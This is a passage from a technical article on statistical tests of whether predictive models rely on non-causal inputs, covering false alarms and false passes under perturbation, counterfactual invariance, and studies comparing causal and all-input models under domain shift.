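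Conditional replacement has its own weakness, because the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), the method can still identify an input that adds nothing if either the model or that estimate is accurate. The paper also describes standard t-tests as invalid for these comparisons.

### Why retraining answers a different question

Hooker and Mentch recommend avoiding extrapolation by removing or shuffling the input and then training a new model. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and doesn't measure how much either relies on the input. If the kiosk's thermometer and the chemist's always agree, the owner can drop the chemist's reading and retrain without losing accuracy, even if the original model used only that reading.

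This may explain one of Hooker and Mentch's results. They trained a random forest on the Washington bicycle data. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained. They attribute the difference to extrapolation, but the data also include the feels-like temperature, which a retrained forest could use instead. The original forest may really have relied on temperature.

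### False passes from redundant inputs

Suppose the owner's spreadsheet contains k identical columns of wrapper weights, and the model splits its coefficient of 0.5 equally among them. Its predictions don't change, but each column now has a coefficient of 0.5/k. The increase in residual variance is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so replacing one column adds only 1.5/k².

| Identical columns | One replaced | All replaced, same draw | All replaced, separate draws |
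|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.825 |

With ten columns, the owner could test each one, find almost no change, and conclude that the litter doesn't affect the model's predictions. Adding up the ten results doesn't help, because they total only 0.15. Replacing all the columns together with the same new value solves the problem. Shuffling each column separately makes some of the changes cancel and creates rows in which the copies have different values.

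The copies don't need to be exact. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived a formula for p inputs that all have correlation t with the target and correlation c with each other. If all the variables are normal with variance 1, shuffling one input raises the squared error of the best predictor by

2 × (t / (1 − c + pc))²

With t = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the increase is 0.98 for a single input, 0.44 for each of two and 0.03 for each of ten. Random forests followed the formula closely in simulations.

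*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes finding the correlated inputs automatically and removing them while shuffling the one of interest. A finished model usually needs all its inputs, so replacing the group is simpler. The group should contain only non-causal inputs. Wrappers are correlated with temperature, so grouping inputs purely by correlation might put the two together. Replacing the group would then change the residuals because of temperature, even in a model that ignored the wrappers. Large groups also carry the risk seen in the driving study, where removing many road users at once could make the recorded outcome wrong.

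Redundant inputs can also cause false alarms if their coefficients cancel. The model X + 5S₁ − 5S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are two copies of the wrapper weight, makes the same predictions on the recorded data as the temperature-only model. Shuffling S₁ alone raises the residual variance from 1 to 161, while replacing both copies with the same new value leaves it at 1. The increase would matter if one of the two readings could fail separately, but it doesn't measure how the model responds to litter.

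### Predictions that change while the residuals don't

The badly tuned kiosk model 2X + 0.5S has already given one false pass, because shuffling the wrappers changed its predictions but not its residual distribution. For a model aX + 0.5S, shuffling removes the covariance between the wrappers and the part of the outcome that aX leaves unexplained. By Fisher and colleagues' formula, this changes the residual variance by 2 − a, which is zero when a = 2. With a = 3, the variance falls from 6.75 to 5.75, so shuffling the wrappers improves the model's predictions. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) similarly describes several models that give an input a weight of 0.5 but differ in how much their errors grow after shuffling.

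Overfitting can produce the same kind of false pass in practice. Suppose the kiosk's humidity sensor is broken and its reading, Z, is pure noise with variance 1. The owner trains a model on only a dozen days and, by chance, gets X + 0.3Z. On new days, the residual is e − 0.3Z, with variance 1.09. Replacing Z with another random reading, Z*, gives e − 0.3Z*, which has the same distribution. The model therefore passes, although the replacement typically changes its predictions by about 0.4. If someone then installed a sensor that read 5 units higher, every prediction would rise by 1.5.

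The result would be different on the dozen training days. If the model is a least-squares fit, its residuals on those days are uncorrelated with Z, so shuffling Z raises the residual variance by about 0.18 on average. A change that appears on the training data but not on new data is therefore a sign of overfitting.

The remedy is to check prediction invariance as well. Fisher and colleagues mention an earlier measure of this kind, by Datta and colleagues, which measures how much predictions change, regardless of the errors. This check doesn't require recorded outcomes. If the model always gives the same output for the same inputs, the check doesn't require a significance test either, because a single changed prediction proves that the model responds to the input.

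The perturbation test is very strict, since a model that gives even a tiny weight to a non-causal input would fail it. The analyst should therefore report the average size of the change in the forecasts next to the corresponding figure for a causal input. The residuals are still useful because they show whether using the non-causal input made the model's forecasts more accurate.

### Ranges and combinations that the test doesn't reach

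A model may rely on an input only in part of its range. Suppose the kiosk model predicts X on most days but adds 2 when the wrapper weight is more than 3 units above average, which happens on about 4% of days. If the owner adds small random errors to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction changes only on days when the weight is already close to that threshold. This affects about 0.4% of days, or less than one day in two summers. Shuffling the weights across days changes about 8% of the predictions, or 14 days' worth over the same period.

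If the threshold were 8 units above average, even shuffling would not reveal the model's reliance, because two summers of records would almost certainly contain no value that high. The reliance would appear only when conditions changed, for example if the park removed its other bins and the kiosk's bin filled up much faster. Hooker and Mentch give a similar warning about methods that measure a model's sensitivity close to the recorded data.

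Wider perturbations reach such thresholds but also create more rows unlike the training data, which can cause false alarms. The analyst has to decide which values the input could plausibly take once the model is in use. Data from other sites and the limits of the measuring equipment can help with this decision.

Some reliance appears only when several inputs change together. Suppose the owner puts three scales under the bin and the model uses the median reading, to protect against a faulty scale. If all three normally agree, replacing any one reading leaves the median unchanged. No prediction changes, so the model passes even the check on prediction invariance. Replacing all three readings with the same new value raises the residual variance by 1.5.

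Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The analyst can start by replacing together the inputs that measure the same thing or share a source, then replace random groups of the remaining non-causal inputs.

A model could also be built to recognise perturbed inputs and behave differently on them.

### Signs and remedies

The table also includes two problems from the earlier cases, low statistical power and wrongly labelled inputs.

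| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: unfamiliar rows | Extreme predictions after marginal replacement but not after conditional replacement | Report both kinds of replacement |
| False alarm: copies with cancelling weights | A huge change when one copy changes, and none when all change together | Replace the copies together |
| False alarm: input wrongly labelled non-causal | Someone who knows the system can explain how the input affects the target | Correct the label |
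| False pass: redundant inputs | Small changes one at a time, and a large change together | Replace the group, with the same new value for exact copies |
| False pass: other inputs almost determine the replaced one | Conditional draws barely differ from the recorded values | Use marginal replacement or replace the group |
| False pass: reliance that doesn't improve accuracy | Predictions change but the residual distribution doesn't | Check prediction invariance |
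| False pass: range too narrow | New values cover less than the range expected in use | Add plausible values from outside the records |
| False pass: inputs that matter only together | Predictions change only when several inputs change | Replace related and random groups |
| False pass: too little data | Replacing a causal input has no detectable effect either | Collect more data or use a more sensitive comparison |

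## Does passing the test predict accuracy on new data?

If a model passes without any of these failures, the analyst can be confident that it doesn't rely on its non-causal inputs. Its error will stay the same if only those inputs start to behave differently. But it won't necessarily be more accurate on new data than a model that failed, because the failed model may have started with a much lower error, and the new data may differ from the old in some other way.

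### What invariance guarantees

The kiosk model that uses only temperature leaves the residual e, so its residual variance is 1.0 however much litter blows into the bin. If a model gives the wrappers a nonzero weight b, its residual variance includes b² times the variance of the litter, and the litter's variance has no upper limit. An owner who wants to guard against the worst case should therefore use temperature alone. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a non-causal model had the lower error on familiar data but the higher error once the correlations between inputs changed.

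Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for inputs such as text, which don't divide neatly into causal and non-causal columns. Let Z be something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when a model predicts a reviewer's star rating from the review. X(z) is the text the reviewer would have written if the genre had been z and everything else had been the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) is the same for every genre z. Unlike input replacement, this definition lets everything in the text that Z affects change with Z.

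The guarantee covers new data in which only the non-causal association between Z and the target has changed, because of a different confounder distribution or a different selection rule. The causal relationships and the overall distribution of the target must stay the same. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate on the new data, but only among invariant predictors.

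Veitch and colleagues also show that the best invariant predictor doesn't always have the smallest worst-case error. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of "helpful" votes that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if that detail would improve predictions everywhere. The best invariant predictor does have the smallest worst-case error if such details add no information about the target beyond Z and the parts of the text that Z doesn't affect, and if no value of Z determines the target.

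### Why the direction of causation matters

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text is a cause of the votes. But reviewers write the text to explain their opinion of the film, so the text is an effect of the star rating.

When the target causes the text, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among cases with the same target value. The predictor can give romances higher ratings on average, but only if romances really get higher ratings. When the text causes the target and a confounder links the target to Z, the output must be independent of Z across all cases. These two conditions generally conflict, so a developer has to know which causes which before training a model to satisfy one of them.

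The guarantee also needs more assumptions when the text is a cause of the votes. If a confounder could change how the text affects the votes, that relationship might differ in every new dataset, and no amount of training data from the original dataset would help.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by training the language model BERT on Amazon reviews, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In the training data, sentiment and label were both positive or both negative in only 30% of cases. They raised that share in the test data, which reversed the association. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply, and at 80% the model that predicted helpfulness did worse than guessing. The correct penalty improved accuracy on the shifted data but slightly reduced it on data like the training data. When a model predicted whether a product was clothing, the wrong penalty made it more sensitive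 to changes in sentiment.

These results support the theory, but the researchers created the reversal themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real associations reverse. It also doesn't show that models should use only causes. A model that predicts star ratings from reviews uses only effects of the rating, and it can still be invariant to genre.

### Sixteen tasks with real changes of domain

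In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the stricter policy of using only causes. They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into domains, such as groups of patients or regions, so they could train models on some domains and test them on others.

They used published research and expert advice to sort the inputs. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the input. A wider "arguably causal" set added inputs that plausibly affect the target, even if the target might also affect them. For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. High blood pressure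 was anti-causal, meaning it is an effect of the target.

A model trained only on causes always passes the perturbation test, since it never receives the other inputs. But in all 16 tasks, models with every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, these models also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when the domain changed. In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

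Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same groups of inputs on several of these tasks. The table gives their average accuracies for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for a simple neural network.

| Inputs | XGBoost, familiar domains | XGBoost, new domains | Neural network, familiar domains | Neural network, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
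| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs helped XGBoost slightly in new domains and made the neural network slightly worse. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only the certainly causal inputs, but much weaker evidence for using all the inputs.

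Nastl and Hardt also tried methods designed to learn stable relationships, but these never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. To check for mistakes in which inputs they had labelled causal, they removed or added single inputs and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only clear exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in new domains without the input that recorded which skill the question tested, although that skill is almost certainly a cause.

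### Why the causal models did worse

The sets of causal inputs were often too small to predict much. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 inputs as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, explain why leaving out inputs reduces accuracy so much when conditions don't change. The smallest set of inputs that contains all the available information about a target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For the kiosk, that means both temperature and wrappers. An unnecessary input adds some estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, but the error from a missing input remains. Dropping the wrappers therefore doubles the squared error however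 many summers the owner records. In simulations with up to 1,000 inputs, Wan and colleagues found that omitting a needed input reduced accuracy more than adding a redundant one for every type of model they reported.

The inputs labelled causal were not necessarily stable either. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many of the inputs whose relationship with the target changed most between domains were labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal inputs, that relationship barely changed. They conclude that some labels were wrong or that the data left out confounders.

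Reddy and colleagues also blame hidden confounders, but their main measurement is unreliable. They report that the information the domain adds about the target, once the inputs are known, is about 2 for seven of eight datasets, but it can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target. Their other figures for hospital readmission imply a value of about 0.08. That would still mean the relationship between inputs and target changes across domains, but by far less, and a hidden confounder is only one possible cause.

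Another explanation is that the non-causal associations still held in the new data. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) shows that a benchmark favours causal models only if the spurious correlation reverses in the new data or becomes sufficiently noisy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) found no sign of such a change in most leading benchmarks, because the models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. The latest version of that paper recommends looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic.

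Average accuracy may hide some failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the new data in several benchmarks for groups of examples on which the better models did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the data. Such a search will tend to find some examples by chance, but the groups shared recognisable features.

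Nastl and Hardt accept that a causal model has the smallest worst-case error if it includes every direct cause and the inputs can change without limit, but they doubt that ordinary datasets meet those conditions. Their study can't show what would happen after a severe change, but given its results, supporters of causal models need to find real datasets where such changes occur.

### The break-even point

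The kiosk example shows how both sides can be right. Let v be the variance of h, the litter that blows in or out of the bin. The residual variance of 0.5X + 0.5S is 0.25 + 0.25v, so, as before, it equals the temperature-only model's when v = 3.

| v | X alone | 0.5X + 0.5S | 0.5X + 0.5S, wrappers shuffled | X and S, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1 (training data) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
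| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

Shuffling the wrappers raises the residual variance by 1.5 in every row, so the size of the increase doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than one that ignores the wrappers. The test shows that the model's predictions would get worse if the litter became much more variable, and the owner has to judge how likely that is.

The last column gives the residual variance after refitting the weights to many new records. It stays below 1 even when v is 9, so the wrappers always carry some useful information. The original model predicts badly because it keeps a weight of 0.5, which suited a more sheltered bin.

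An owner who expects some change could also choose a smaller weight b from the start. The model (1 − b)X + bS has a residual variance of (1 − b)² + b²v, so it beats temperature alone until v reaches 2/b − 1. With b = 0.2, that limit is 9 instead of 3. The model then tolerates much more change but benefits less from the wrappers on the training data, where its residual variance is 0.68.

### Proxies for an unmeasured cause

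A non-causal input is often useful because it is a proxy for an unmeasured cause. Zuo and Wang (2026) analyse when such a proxy is worth keeping in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. Their condition gives the same break-even point for the kiosk as for the wrappers, but it also covers changes in the unmeasured cause.

Suppose ice-cream sales are X + G, where X is still the temperature and G is glare, which the owner doesn't measure. Sunscreen sales are G + k, where k is everything else that affects them. X, G and k are independent, each with variance 1. The best available predictor is the temperature plus half of sunscreen sales. The table gives the mean squared error, which also counts errors that are the same every day.

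| Change | Temperature alone | Temperature and sunscreen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Glare rises by 2 units | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| A promotion raises sunscreen sales by 2 units | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In a brighter summer, the temperature-only model forecasts 2 units too low every day, even though it uses only a real cause and would pass the test on sunscreen. The model that uses sunscreen sales corrects half of that error because those sales rise too. During the promotion, the temperature-only model is more accurate, because the promotion raises sunscreen sales without affecting ice-cream sales.

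The recorded inputs are identical after either change, because temperatures are the same and sunscreen sales are 2 units higher in both cases. Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based only on the inputs can choose correctly in such a case. The owner would have to know about the promotion or see some of the new ice-cream sales.

Some other changes can be distinguished. If sunscreen sales became much more erratic and the owner knew that glare had not, dropping sales as an input would make sense. Zuo and Wang built a method that learns from past environments when to drop inputs. On the Washington bicycle data, with each day as an environment, its mean squared error was 33.8, versus 35.1 for ordinary least squares. Invariant causal prediction found no usable inputs and had an error of 47.4. The best method, with an error of 30.4, adjusted the weight of every input to each day's weather. All the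 inputs were weather measurements that plausibly affect cycling, so this experiment shows the benefit of adapting to conditions more than that of keeping non-causal proxies.

A few outcomes from the new setting can help an analyst choose between models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression when data from the old setting are plentiful. Its example is predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones, where one symptom may look different while another stays the same. A model that used only the causes of cancer would miss the information in the stable symptom.

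Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new outcomes needed to choose reliably between candidate models is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in their squared error. For the kiosk's wrappers, that difference is 1.5 when v = 9 but only 0.1 when v = 3.4, so choosing reliably takes about 15 times as many days when v = 3.4. With simple cross-validation it can take about 225 times as many, because the number of outcomes needed can grow with the inverse square of the difference. A wrong choice matters least when the models are hardest to tell apart, because their errors are then similar. Knowing the causes helps most when changes are large, which is also when they are easiest to detect.

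### Changes that the test doesn't cover

**The causes start to affect the target differently.** Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. If the kiosk raised its prices and each degree of warmth then brought only half as many extra sales, the residual variance of the temperature-only model would rise from 1.0 to 1.25. The model that uses wrappers fails the test, but its residual variance would rise only from 0.5 to 0.56, because the wrappers reflect what people bought.

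**A causal input leaves its past range.** Records from two mild summers can't show whether sales keep rising at 40 °C or fall because people stay at home. Replacing the wrappers doesn't test this, and neither does shuffling temperature, which uses only recorded values. Predictions outside the past range can be badly wrong. In Zuo and Wang's study of incomes in US states, one version of a model that adjusted its weights to each state had a mean squared error of 24.1 for Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary least squares. Alaska's input statistics were far from those of the training states.

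**A new variable becomes important.** If a rival kiosk opens across the path, its prices become a cause of sales, but the model has no input for them. An analyst can't perturb a missing input, so the test would give the same results whether or not a rival was coming. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) distinguishes this problem from a change in the distribution of existing variables. The owner would have to notice the rival, start recording its prices and retrain the model.
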